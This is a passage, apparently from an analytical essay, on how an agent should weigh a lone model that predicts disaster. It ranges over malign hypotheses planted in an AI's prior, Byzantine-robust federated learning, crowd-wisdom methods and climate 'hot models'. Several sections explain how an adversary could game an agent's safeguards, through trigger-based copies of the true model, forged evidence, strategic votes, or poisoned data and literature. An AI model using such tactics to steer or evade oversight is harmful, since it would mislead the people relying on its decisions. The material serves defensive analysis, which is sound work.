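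When ε is small, though, the rule can override a lone model. If twenty models have equal weight and ε is 10%, nineteen outweigh one by 90 percentage points and the agent acts. This is safe if the lone model is planted, but the agent causes the disaster if the lone model is correct and the other nineteen are wrong without being malign. Kosoy rules out this second case by assuming that a predictor without malign hypotheses is safe.

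Kosoy also assumes that asking the mentor can never make safe behaviour unsafe, but says this is open to question. Demski considers this assumption the weakest point of any method in which the agent asks when models disagree, because a malign hypothesis can control when the agent asks. For example, it could make a self-driving car hand over to its passenger in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. Each hypothesis can force only one such question before the answer eliminates it, but one could be enough to cause harm.

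### Is ε/δ manageable?

Christiano agreed that the rule settles how many questions are needed when the mentor's behaviour is deterministic. For a mentor who acts partly at random, he expected the number to grow with the square of ε/δ, because planted models could then make small shifts in probability instead of one obvious error. But he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ, even before squaring, is at least 2^100 (about 10^30). Asking that many questions at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

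Under the simplicity prior, if the shortest planted model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, it has 2^100 times the weight. Christiano imagines models a trillion bits long, for which 100 bits is 0.00000001% of the length, and says it would be surprising if the two lengths matched more closely than that.

Cohen's best guess is that the correct model is shorter than the planted one. A planted model has to compute the truth before it can determine when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should make a shorter model by itself. Christiano answers that a part can be longer than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. He adds that if Cohen were right, the agent would never need to ask a mentor, because it could use the shortest model that fits the data.

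Cohen also argued that the number of planted models matters more than their weight, because one question eliminates a planted model however much weight it has. Christiano pointed out that if one planted model is 100 bits shorter than the true model, an adversary could fill those bits with meaningless padding in about 2^100 ways, each giving another planted model. Cohen accepted this point.

Kosoy at first argued that ε/δ would be large only if the agent were in a simulation, in which case its designers would have worse problems. Kosoy later withdrew this argument, then suggested a different prior, under which saving bits on where the data come from would give a model little advantage. Christiano was wary of this because an adversary would need to find only one flaw that the designers had overlooked.

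Nobody in this exchange could measure ε or δ. The logarithmic part of Kosoy's formula is small for any plausible ε, so whether the method is practical depends almost entirely on a ratio, and informed people's estimates of that ratio differ by a factor of at least 2^100.

### Honest outliers in distributed training

The same ambiguity arises in machine learning, where researchers can measure the harm it causes. In *federated learning*, several participants, such as hospitals, train one shared model without pooling their records. Each participant uses its own data to calculate a change to the model, called an update, and a server combines the updates, usually by averaging them. A participant is *Byzantine* if it may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction.

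A server can guard against Byzantine participants by using a robust rule instead of averaging their updates. It might take the median or trimmed mean of each number in the updates, or use Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours. These rules limit the influence of participants whose updates disagree with the rest, just as an agent might discard a model that disagrees with the others.

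In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) describe a server that receives one "weird" update. It may come from an attacker, in which case the server should ignore it, or from an honest participant with rare and valuable data. They prove that the server can't always distinguish the two, and that this sets a minimum error for every possible method.

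A small example shows where the minimum comes from. Nine participants report 0 and a tenth reports 10, and the server has to estimate the average of the honest values. The right answer is 0 if the tenth participant is an attacker and 1 if it is honest. The server receives the same ten numbers either way and has to give the same answer, so in one of the two cases it is wrong by at least 0.5.

In general, let *s* be the share of participants who may be attackers and ζ² the variance among honest participants. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the unavoidable squared error in the training signal is of the order of

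*s* × ζ²

More computation doesn't reduce this minimum error. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives a similar minimum from two training problems that give the server identical results. The minimum disappears only if there are no attackers or the honest participants all agree. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) likewise finds that no meaningful guarantee is possible unless something limits the differences between honest participants.

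Karimireddy and colleagues also measured how much accuracy robust rules lose when everyone is honest. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits using 20 participants whose data differed, with some digits much rarer than others. In a separate test with no rare digits, one participant in five was an attacker who copied an honest participant's updates. The table shows the trained model's accuracy.

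| Rule | Rare digits, no attackers | No rare digits, one in five an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median of each number | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Shortening long updates | 98.8% | 91.5% |

In the first test, models trained with Krum and the two medians learned to recognize only the two or three most common digits. The same rules reached about 98% accuracy when every participant had similar data, so the differences between honest participants caused the loss in accuracy. Shortening the long updates, which limits an outlier's influence without discarding the outlier, did not reduce accuracy in this test.

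The copying attack is harder to detect than an outlier because each attacker sends a copy of an honest participant's update. This makes that update look more common than it is. An adversary could do the same to a model set by adding copies of an optimistic model, which would make a correct lone model look even more isolated.

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, found the same difficulty in 54,214 training runs on heart disease, breast cancer and skin lesion data from real medical centres. Most of the robust rules reduced the influence of whichever centre had the most unusual updates. For heart disease this was the smallest centre, with 6% of the data, but in the other two datasets it tended to be the larger centres.

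Malkani then made each centre an attacker in turn and compared the result with a run in which that centre was absent, to separate the harm done by the attack from the loss of the centre's honest data. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked, accuracy under robust rules that counted every centre equally fell by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points because its honest data were missing, and by another 2.3 to 3.8 because of the attack. For heart disease, the missing data lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 points and the attack made little difference. Wrongly excluding an honest centre of that size would therefore do more damage than these attacks did.

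Weighting centres by the size of their data created a different problem. The largest skin-lesion centre held 53.4% of the training images, so it could determine a weighted median alone. When it attacked, rules that depended on the weights lost 16.1 to 25.1 points because of the attack itself.

The ambiguity is worse when a system deliberately gives more influence to the participants it serves badly. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which honest participants with high error rates send larger updates by design. An attacker can send an update of the same size, so size alone can't separate attackers from honest participants. Under the most damaging of seven attacks on an image-recognition task, accuracy fell to 13.2% with a trimmed mean and 21.7% with Krum. The paper's own method reached 73.9%. Across four tasks, it wrongly rejected between 0 and 9.7% of the updates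 from honest participants with high error rates. To tell the two groups apart, it needs information that the updates don't contain, in the form of a small set of trusted, labelled examples.

Other researchers leave the problem open. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that fairness collapses when the server takes medians, and calls for methods that can distinguish minorities' updates from attacks. *LEAN* (2026) assumes that every participant is honest, specifically to avoid making that distinction.

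A server that trims also needs an estimate of the number of attackers, much as Kosoy's agent needs an estimate of ε. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that if the estimate is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose eight of ten participants report 0 and two attackers report a million. A server set up for one attacker drops one value from each end, and the remaining eight average 125,000. But if the server drops more values to be safe, it discards more honest reports.

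### Worst-case training and corrupted examples

A designer might give outliers more weight instead of trimming them. *Distributionally robust* training, which resembles maximin, does this with training examples. It minimises the error on the hardest part of the data rather than the average error, so that the model also works for small groups.

The hardest examples may be hard because their data are wrong. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) tested this in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, using models that predict how long patients will survive. One simulation had 3,000 training cases, with 90% from a majority group, 8% from a minority group and 2% corrupted. They scored each model by the share of patient pairs it ranked in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5.

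An ordinary model scored about 0.55 on the group where it did worst. Worst-case training was unstable because it kept giving more weight to the corrupted cases. Kim and colleagues then changed the method to discount the worst-fitting 5% of the data before selecting the hardest remaining cases. Training became stable, and the lowest group score rose to nearly 0.70.

Their tests on data from real patients, with some survival times deliberately corrupted, gave more mixed results. In one comparison on breast-cancer data, the worst-served group's score was 0.50 with an ordinary model, 0.57 with worst-case training alone and 0.61 with trimming added. On a second dataset, the scores were 0.62, 0.63 and 0.63, too close to tell apart given how much they varied between runs.

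Trimming helped the minority in the simulation because the corrupted cases were more extreme than the minority's cases. Kim and colleagues gave the corrupted cases a survival pattern opposite to the majority's and twice as strong, so the method could discount them first. An adversary who knew about the trimming could make the corrupted cases resemble the minority's, and the method could then remove them only by removing real patients too.

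## Tests for telling contrived models from correct ones

When only one model predicts disaster, a cautious agent can test that model by examining how it works, where it came from, what supports it and what the other models predict. Any of these tests can lead the agent to accept a contrived or planted model or to reject a correct one.

Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, considers losing a correct model much more dangerous than keeping a contrived one. A hypothesis that wrongly predicts harm only makes an AI more conservative than it should be, but an AI that lacks the correct hypothesis can be confidently wrong about harm. This may understate the problem of false alarms, which add up quickly when any model can veto an action. Still, when the possible harm is irreversible, it is usually better for a test to let some contrived models through than to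 reject correct ones.

### Complexity

An agent needs only the model's description in some fixed language to apply this test. Bengio favours the simplicity prior, under which adding a disaster clause of *k* bits to a model multiplies its starting weight by 2^−*k*.

Suppose the original model puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, as the nineteen optimistic models do in the twenty-model example, and the added clause makes disaster certain. If the clause is six bits long, the contrived model gets 1.5% of the weight, the action is worth −0.65, and an agent that averages the two models doesn't take it. With a seven-bit clause, the action is worth +0.12 and the agent takes it. But as in Pascal's mugging, a longer clause can still stop the agent if the predicted loss is large enough.

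But natural thresholds also take bits to describe. Suppose an agent controls the heating in a house and has data only from days when the rooms were between 5°C and 25°C. It is considering turning the heating off during a frost. One model predicts that the pipes never burst, and another that they burst below 0°C. Specifying that threshold out of about a thousand possible values takes ten bits. A contrived clause, under which the pipes burst once someone has adjusted the thermostat 612 times, takes about as many. The complexity test therefore penalises both clauses about equally, even though the one about freezing is true.

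The freezing model can avoid the penalty if it also explains other things. A theory of water that accounts for ice on the garden pond already includes the freezing point, so it predicts the burst pipes without an extra clause. Bengio makes the related point that an AI can describe an established scientific theory by citing the paper that contains it. A citation of 24 bits is enough to pick out one document from nearly 17 million, however long the theory is.

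This discount favours lone models that apply accepted science to a new case. It penalises a correct model that introduces something new. An adversary could also exploit it by getting a false theory into the literature. Bengio assumes that the data are genuine and not consistently wrong. A planted model may also be short, as Christiano argued about models that simulate whole civilisations.

### Track record

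An agent can quickly identify a model that is bad at ordinary prediction by comparing its past forecasts with what happened. If a good model assigns 90% probability to each outcome that occurs and its rival assigns 80%, after fifty outcomes the good model's weight relative to the rival's has grown by a factor of about 360.

A model that matches the correct one until a trigger occurs passes this test perfectly. An agent could try both models on invented cases, but it would see a difference only in cases that contain the trigger. If the trigger appears in one case in a million, 10,000 random cases have only a 1% chance of including it.

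Even without an adversary, a long record may also fail to favor a correct lone model over its rivals. Bengio points out that several causal models can fit even infinite observational data, which come from watching a system without interfering with it. Suppose a valve on a tank is open on half of all days, and the tank overheats on 80% of the days when the valve is open and 20% of the days when it is closed. One model could be that the open valve causes the heat, and another that the operators open the valve because the tank is hot. Both can match the record exactly, but only the first predicts that an agent would cause overheating by opening the valve.

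The agent needs a record of predictions about similar interventions, because a model with an excellent record on the weather may be worthless for predicting what a valve will do. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, describes a comparable mistake about people, the "guru fallacy", in which analysts turn experts' opinions into probabilities without evidence that the experts are competent on the specific question.

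### A mechanism with checkable consequences

Some models include a reason for the disaster they predict, and the agent may be able to check that reason without taking the dangerous action. For example, if pipes burst because water expands as it freezes, a full, sealed bottle of water should burst in a freezer.

The agent should look for consequences of a model that are unlikely under its rivals. Suppose the bottle has a 95% chance of bursting under the freezing model and a 5% chance under its rivals. If it bursts, the odds in favour of the freezing model increase by a factor of 19. A model that started with a weight of 0.1% would have 1.9% after one such success, 27% after two independent ones and 87% after three. If the bottle stayed intact in the first test, the model's weight would fall to about 0.005%. A few small experiments can therefore give a correct model a high weight even if it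 started with very little.

In the contrived model μ_E, pressing a button ends all reward. No one can test this without pressing the button, so an agent that required a testable mechanism would reject the model.

A contrived model can pass a test of its mechanism if an adversary attaches a false prediction to a true mechanism. A planted model might hold that water expands as it freezes and that burst pipes release a poisonous gas. If the agent freezes a full bottle of water and it bursts, the result raises the weight of this model and of an otherwise identical model without the gas by the same factor, so it provides no evidence for the gas. The agent has to check that the disaster follows from the part of the mechanism it has tested.

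The agent also has to know that a model's stated mechanism actually produces its predictions. Bengio proposes training an AI to favour hypotheses that can be converted into natural language and back with as little error as possible, so that people can inspect them. This would make it harder for a model to include a plausible explanation that plays no part in its predictions. He accepts that some of the content will remain implicit. Chemists, for example, rely on approximations because nobody can solve the quantum equations exactly for more than a few atoms.

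The test works worst for correct models whose predicted disaster has no small-scale version. If a danger appears only when the whole system is running, every safe experiment will give the result that the optimistic models predict. A model that captures a real pattern but not its cause also fails the test, even though its prediction may be right.

### Hansson's symmetry tests

When a lone model has neither evidence nor a mechanism behind it, its veto rests on the bare possibility that it is right. In debates about nanotechnology, critics and enthusiasts alike often argue from what the technology *might* do. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls these "mere possibility arguments". The negative version goes:

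1. Action A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. Therefore nobody should do A.

Anyone can make up an unlimited number of models that predict disaster. Almost any action might start a war through some chain of social conflicts, but so might almost any alternative. Hansson therefore proposes two tests, both of which involve looking for an opposing story that is at least as plausible.

In the *test of alternative effects*, the agent looks for a good outcome of the same action. A brain implant might let someone control another person's behaviour, but it might also restore a disabled person's use of their limbs. In the *test of alternative causes*, the agent looks for a comparable disaster from *not* taking the action. Critics of nanotechnology warn that it could widen the gap between rich and poor, but so could any useful new technology, including those that would be funded instead.

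The test of alternative causes works well against a model like μ_E. Pressing the button might end all reward, but so might leaving it alone, and the clause predicting the second disaster is about as long as the first and just as unsupported. An agent that applied the test would ignore both clauses, but it would lose Cohen and Hutter's guarantee.

The test also counts disasters that the status quo would cause, which the unanimity rule ignores. In the reservoir example, if the evidence for the two models is equally good, model Y's prediction of a burst dam cancels the argument from model X's prediction of a flood. Hansson notes that an opposing possibility of equal weight only cancels the original argument and doesn't show that the action is right. The agent still needs another reason to lower the water.

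Some unsupported warnings pass both tests. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who puts a newly finished pistol to his head for fun and is about to pull the trigger. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should still listen, because pulling the trigger offers no benefit comparable to a life and there is no equally plausible way in which putting the pistol down would kill him.

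The result depends on which stories people think of and how plausible they find them. Hansson warns against selecting only the possibilities that support a view one already holds, and an agent that wants to act could invent opposing stories until one seemed good enough. The search may also be inconclusive. Hansson leaves unresolved a dispute about insect-sized flying robots, which might serve as weapons or be used by terrorists, but might also prevent wars by improving intelligence and make it harder for terrorists to hide. Betz's *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016) describes such symmetry arguments as "weak and preliminary", because fuller reasoning will make them obsolete.

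An adversary can defeat the tests by planting a model along with a forged measurement, which gives it more support than any opposing model the agent could make up. A correct model fails the tests if nobody has yet found the evidence that would distinguish it from its opposite.

### Possible, impossible and not yet refuted

Betz calls a possibility *verified* when people have shown that it is consistent with current knowledge, and *falsified* when they have shown that it is not. Many disasters fall into neither group, because nobody has shown how they could happen or ruled them out.

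Agents can mishandle this middle group in two ways. They may treat anything outside the verified range as impossible, which Betz calls the verificationist fallacy and illustrates with projections of sea-level rise. They may also conclude that a disaster is impossible because they have refuted every proposed account of how it could happen, even though there may be others that nobody has thought of. Betz finds this mistake in an argument for the safety of a particle collider.

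A simulation verifies that a disaster is possible only if its model, parameters and starting conditions are all consistent with what scientists know. Betz thinks climate, energy and economic models generally fail this standard because they include simplifications that their makers know to be false. A lone simulation of disaster therefore may not show that the disaster is possible, and by the same standard, the nineteen optimistic simulations do not show that a safe outcome is possible.

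This classification measures how well a prediction is supported, not whether it is true. It can stop an agent from discarding a correct lone model just because nobody has yet shown how the disaster could happen. But μ_E also belongs to the middle group unless the agent knows enough about buttons to rule it out. A careful adversary would make a planted model consistent with everything the agent knows.

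### Surprisingly popular answers

The tests so far examine a lone model by itself or against a made-up opponent. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the rest of the group instead. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of what share of other people will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more common than people predicted.

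The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect most people to get it wrong.

Prelec and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose 60% of people would say yes in the real world, where Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90% would in an imaginary world where it is. People know these two figures but not which world they are in. If they consider the two worlds equally likely before recalling any evidence, the calculation goes as follows:

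- Someone who says yes puts a 60% chance on the world where Philadelphia is the capital, and so predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% will say yes.
- Someone who says no puts a 20% chance on that world, and so predicts 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.
- Since 60% of people say yes, the average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73.2%.

60% say yes and 40% say no, but people expected only 26.8% to say no. That makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

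The general proof for two answers works the same way. The correct answer gets more votes than it would if the other answer were correct. Each person's prediction of its vote share is a weighted average of its shares in these two cases, so the average prediction is lower than the actual share.

Asking people how confident they are does not achieve the same thing. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with opposite correct answers for which ideal respondents would give the same votes with the same levels of confidence. Any method that uses only votes and confidence must therefore get one of the questions wrong.

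The method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 48% fewer on the capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. On the 290 questions with recorded confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

The result on general knowledge was probably weaker because people had little idea how others would answer. For 81% of those questions, they predicted a split between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of the questions elsewhere. The economist Aurélien Baillon, in an article on the MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences website, points out that if people have no idea what others think and guess 50/50, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's.

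On artworks, the method reduced the share of votes needed to classify a piece as expensive from 50% to about 25%. This helps minorities substantially, but a lone model among twenty has only 5% of the votes.

### Why one adversary can break the method

In principle, the method can select an answer that only one model gives. Suppose nineteen optimistic models each estimate that 2% of the set predicts disaster, and the one model that does predict it estimates 5%. The average estimate is 2.15%, but the actual share is one in twenty, or 5%. Disaster is therefore the surprisingly popular answer, and the agent holds back.

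The agent would also hold back if the model predicting disaster were planted, because one vote in a set of twenty is 5% of the total, and few models predict that a rare disaster will get that large a share. The proof assumes an unlimited number of respondents, among whom one vote makes no difference.

An adversary could also use the method to suppress a correct prediction. Suppose one of the nineteen optimists is a planted model that votes "safe" but predicts that everyone else will vote "disaster". The average expectation rises to

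(18 × 2% + 5% + 100%) / 20 = 7.05%

The lone model's 5% now falls short of expectations, so the agent takes the dangerous action.

As *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes, the method assumes that respondents don't answer strategically. To discourage manipulation, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people under the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions and surprisingly common answers. But the payment won't deter an adversary who cares more about blocking an action. Incentives can also backfire. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment with peer prediction, a related way of paying people for honest answers, in which participants soon learned to game the payments. People who were simply asked to reflect gave more truthful reports.

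Respondents also need to know something about one another. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec explains that the method asks a crowd to reflect on what it knows, and adds, "That's not something particles can do." Most climate and engineering models can't do it either. A simulation of a dam predicts water pressure, not what other simulations of the dam will predict. If a programmer adds those predictions by hand, they reflect the programmer's knowledge.

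In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) calculated the expected votes from how often the language models' answers matched, rather than by asking the models about one another. They proved that, if the models' errors are independent, this version of the method gives the correct answer a smaller average lead than a majority vote does. In a simulation of four models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, it chose the correct one of two answers 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a majority vote.

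Ai and colleagues think this is because language models share fewer of the systematic biases that the method corrects in people. But a correct lone model matters most when the others share an error, and majority voting also did badly on such questions. Ai and colleagues selected 13,886 multiple-choice questions on which at least two of four real language models had chosen the same wrong answer. A majority vote got 17.2% of these right. Weighting the models by their estimated accuracy raised this only to 24.8%.

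### A short list and a trusted sample

Trimming by disagreement assumes that most of the data or models are trustworthy. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what a learner can do when most of the data may be untrustworthy. In its setting, a fraction α of the data points are drawn from one distribution. The rest can be anything, including points chosen by an adversary who has seen those draws.

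If half the points cluster around 0 and half around 10, no method can determine which cluster is genuine, but a learner can report both. *List-decodable learning* produces a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to correct. An adversary can't easily make the list long. Fake points that resemble the genuine ones shift the answer only slightly. To shift it a lot, they have to form a separate cluster, which the learner can list as another candidate.

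Suppose the learner wants to estimate the average of the honest points. The number of candidates on the list is at most a constant times 1/α, and the distance from the best candidate to the true average is at most a constant times

σ × √(log(2/α) / α)

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of the honest distribution in any direction. Leaving out the constant, this comes to 5.5σ if 10% of the points are honest, 8.6σ if 5% are and 23σ if 1% are. When at least 51% are honest, one candidate is enough.

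The guarantee has three main conditions. The honest points must be independent draws from a single distribution, their variance must be limited, and there must be at least as many of them as the data have dimensions. The chance that the guarantee fails then shrinks exponentially as the number of honest points grows.

The learner chooses from the list using a few points that someone has verified. Charikar and colleagues call this *semi-verified learning*. The number of verified points needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a list of 400 needs about twice as many as a list of 20. For some problems, one verified point is enough.

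This improves on trimming because a correct minority stays on the list however large the dishonest majority is. But the best candidate may still be inaccurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, and that a learner who uses trusted data to choose from such a list is left with the same error. For some problems, the 2016 bound is useless. Charikar and colleagues give the example of sorting points into two classes, where a learner who ignored the data could do at least as well as the bound guarantees.

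The method also needs a group of honest points. A lone model among twenty is a single point, so the method's guarantee barely applies to it. The agent would do better to apply the method to the raw observations behind the models, which may include hundreds of honest reports that support the minority view.

Finally, the verified points must come from the distribution that the agent wants to learn about. If two candidate models differ only about an action that nobody has tried, the agent can't use a trusted sample of ordinary days to choose between them. Even if the disaster occurred in one case in a thousand, ten verified cases would have only a 1% chance of including it. The agent needs trusted information about the disputed action itself, which it gets by asking its mentor, as in Christiano's example.

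### Provenance

An agent can also check who built a model and from what data, who could have altered it, and who gains if its prediction blocks the action. This is the only one of these tests that directly concerns an adversary's motive.

A source's motive for predicting disaster should reduce the agent's confidence in the prediction, but it doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. Suppose 20 out of every 100 lone predictions of disaster from disinterested sources are right. A source that profits from vetoes might issue the same 100 predictions and another 100 that it made up. Its predictions would be right 10% of the time. That is well above the break-even figure of about 3% in the twenty-model example, so the agent should heed them.

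People who would benefit from a veto are often the best informed. Those who live below a dam benefit if the agent leaves the gates closed, and they may also know better than anyone how quickly the river rises. The agent should examine the optimistic models in the same way, because a company that profits from an action has a reason to supply models that predict a good outcome.

The investigation can also show whether the models that agree share a source. Betz warns against treating the fraction of models that predict an outcome as the probability of that outcome, because a collection of models is not a random sample of the possible models.

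*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that diversity helps. It compares groups of language models chosen for diversity in the processes that seem to generate their answers with other groups of similar ability. When each group took a majority vote, the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge, where the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. They also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered per 100. That is a good trade for a cautious agent if it can take unanswered questions to a mentor.

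Provenance fails as a test when the record is false or doesn't exist. An adversary can pass a planted model through a respected institution, or corrupt an honest team's data without the team knowing. A contrived model that the agent generated itself, by listing every short program, has no author and nobody who gains from it. An agent that relies too heavily on reputation will also dismiss a correct model because its source is obscure or unpopular.

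The table compares the tests, with Betz's classification listed alongside Hansson's.

| Test | What it catches | Contrived or planted models it misses | Correct models it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Long disaster clauses added to a simpler model | Short clauses, and false theories that the literature already contains | Models with a real threshold or a new theory |
| Track record | Models that predict ordinary events badly | Copies of the true model that differ only after a trigger | Models whose advantage concerns an untried action |
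| Checkable mechanism | Clauses with no consequences before the disaster | False predictions attached to a true mechanism | Models of dangers that appear only at full scale |
| Symmetry and possibility | Unsupported stories with an equally plausible opposite | Models that come with forged evidence | Models whose supporting evidence nobody has found yet |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Majority errors that an informed minority expects | A single planted vote or dishonest prediction in a small set | Models whose votes fall short of inflated expectations |
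| Short list and trusted sample | Dishonest majorities that conflict with the trusted data | Models that differ only where there are no trusted data | Lone models with too few honest observations behind them |
| Provenance | Suspicious motives, and copies presented as independent models | Models with a false history or no author | Models from interested or unpopular sources |

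## Real cases of lone models that predicted disaster

In real disputes, nobody knows how much weight each model deserves, and the event that would settle the matter may be decades away. The four cases here concern global warming, a tsunami, earthquakes near nuclear plants and a particle collider.

### Climate models that ran hot

Climate centres around the world run the same experiments on their models so that scientists can compare the results. The generation of models known as CMIP6 informed the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Scientists compare these models by two measures:

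- *equilibrium climate sensitivity* is how much the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles
- *transient climate response* is how much it has warmed at the moment of doubling, if carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year

According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), 18% of the CMIP6 models had an equilibrium sensitivity above 5°C. More than a quarter had a higher sensitivity than any model of the previous generation.

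These hot models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that scientists tested had trouble simulating the last ice age. The IPCC put the likely (66% probability) range of equilibrium sensitivity at 2.5 to 4°C. It also stopped relying on the plain average of the models and adjusted its projections to fit observations, which lowered the expected temperature in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7°C, depending on the emissions scenario.

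The IPCC's method produced only global averages, which are little use to someone studying floods in one region. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and his co-authors therefore suggested in *Nature* that researchers could drop every model whose sensitivity fell outside the IPCC's likely range, a shortcut they explained in the Carbon Brief article. Screening by transient response (1.4 to 2.2°C) drops about 40% of the models, and screening by equilibrium sensitivity drops about 60%. Either way, the remaining models roughly reproduce the IPCC's projections.

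Hausfather and his co-authors still saw a greater than 5% chance that the true sensitivity was above 5°C, so they did not want to discard the hot models altogether. They advised researchers to study likely outcomes with the screened models and unlikely but severe outcomes with the hot ones.

This screen trims models by evidence. The likely range came from temperature records, ancient climates and physics, not from how much the models differed from one another, and the screen removes models that are too cool as well as too hot.

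### What the screen removes

Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected to the proposal in a letter to *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount ‘hot’ models*. Swaminathan, Schewe and colleagues (2024) tested whether sensitivity is a good reason to drop a model from a regional study in *Regional Impacts Poorly Constrained by Climate Sensitivity*.

Researchers used 18 climate models to calculate how heavy monsoon rain, drought and fire weather would change by the end of the century in ten regional cases. Most models had several simulations, so they made many different combinations, each with one simulation per model. They then counted how many combinations showed a significant correlation between the projected change and the models' sensitivity.

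The correlation was significant in every combination for fire weather in the Amazon, in 78% for monsoon rain in India and in 33% for fire weather in Australia. In the other seven cases it was significant in less than 5% of combinations, about as often as chance might produce. In those cases, a researcher who screens models by sensitivity drops them for a reason almost unrelated to the question being studied.

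A hot model may also be unusually good at simulating something else, such as monsoons. Swaminathan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of how well 24 models simulated today's monsoons. Three of the best five had a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C, and the other two were below 2.7°C.

The objection is weaker where the correlation is strong. If a model warms the whole planet too quickly, it probably exaggerates fire in the Amazon too. But many impact studies use the same five climate models, and screening out the hottest of these would make the studies miss the upper half of the range that cooler CMIP6 models project for Indian monsoon rain and Amazon fire weather.

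Hausfather and his co-authors also suggested keeping every model and looking at its climate when it reaches a given level of warming, such as 2°C, whatever the year. A model that reaches 2°C too soon may still describe a 2°C world well. However, this method doesn't show when that warming will arrive, which someone planning flood defences also needs to know.

### New evidence on the hot models

Later work challenged the evidence behind the screen. Since 2001, satellites have measured how much sunlight the Earth absorbs and how much heat it emits to space. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that both have increased strongly, and that models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce this. Every model with an equilibrium sensitivity of 2.93°C or less fell outside the satellite range. That would rule out a model at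 2.7°C, even though it passes the screen of 2.5 to 4°C.

This is evidence against the low-sensitivity models, but it doesn't prove the high-sensitivity ones right. However, Frontiers Planet Prize's *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models* reports the team's remark that many high-sensitivity models compare favourably with the satellite data.

Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, investigated why surface temperatures had favoured cooler models. Earlier studies had mostly judged the models by warming up to 2014. Natural variations, including a run of cool years in the Pacific, held down temperatures in that period. Correcting for this raised one earlier estimate of the transient response by 0.21°C, and adding the years up to 2024 brought the total correction to about 0.3°C.

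| Evidence | Transient response | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC's likely range, used for the screen | 1.4–2.2°C | 1.8°C |
| Surface temperatures, 1981–2024, uncorrected | 1.2–2.2°C | 1.7°C |
| Satellite data, 2001–2024, uncorrected | 1.8–3.0°C | 2.4°C |
| Both kinds of data, corrected | 1.9–2.6°C | 2.25°C |

A screen set to the last range would readmit models between 2.2 and 2.6°C and drop those between 1.4 and 1.9°C. Trimming models by evidence had failed in a way the theory allows, since a run of misleading data can lower the weight of a good model. Gyuleva called the choice of years "really bad luck" in an interview for *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026).

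Aris goes too far in writing that the discarded models "were right". The hottest CMIP6 models, with a transient response of about 3°C, remain outside the new range. Gyuleva told Aris that the results need confirmation from other evidence. No model matched both the temperature trend since 1981 and the satellite trends since 2001, so the models may share a fault that neither test can correct.

Two other studies from 2026 also give the hotter models some support:

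- Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, compared 30 models with the average size of the energy imbalance instead of its trend. The best match came from models with an equilibrium sensitivity of 3 to 5°C, a range that includes some models the screen drops but not the very hottest.
- Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, weighted 37 models by their fit to temperatures from 2016 to 2024. Some hot models kept moderate weights, while seven models fell close to zero. The median projection for 2100 was 2.67°C of warming, compared with 2.39°C using the IPCC's figures.

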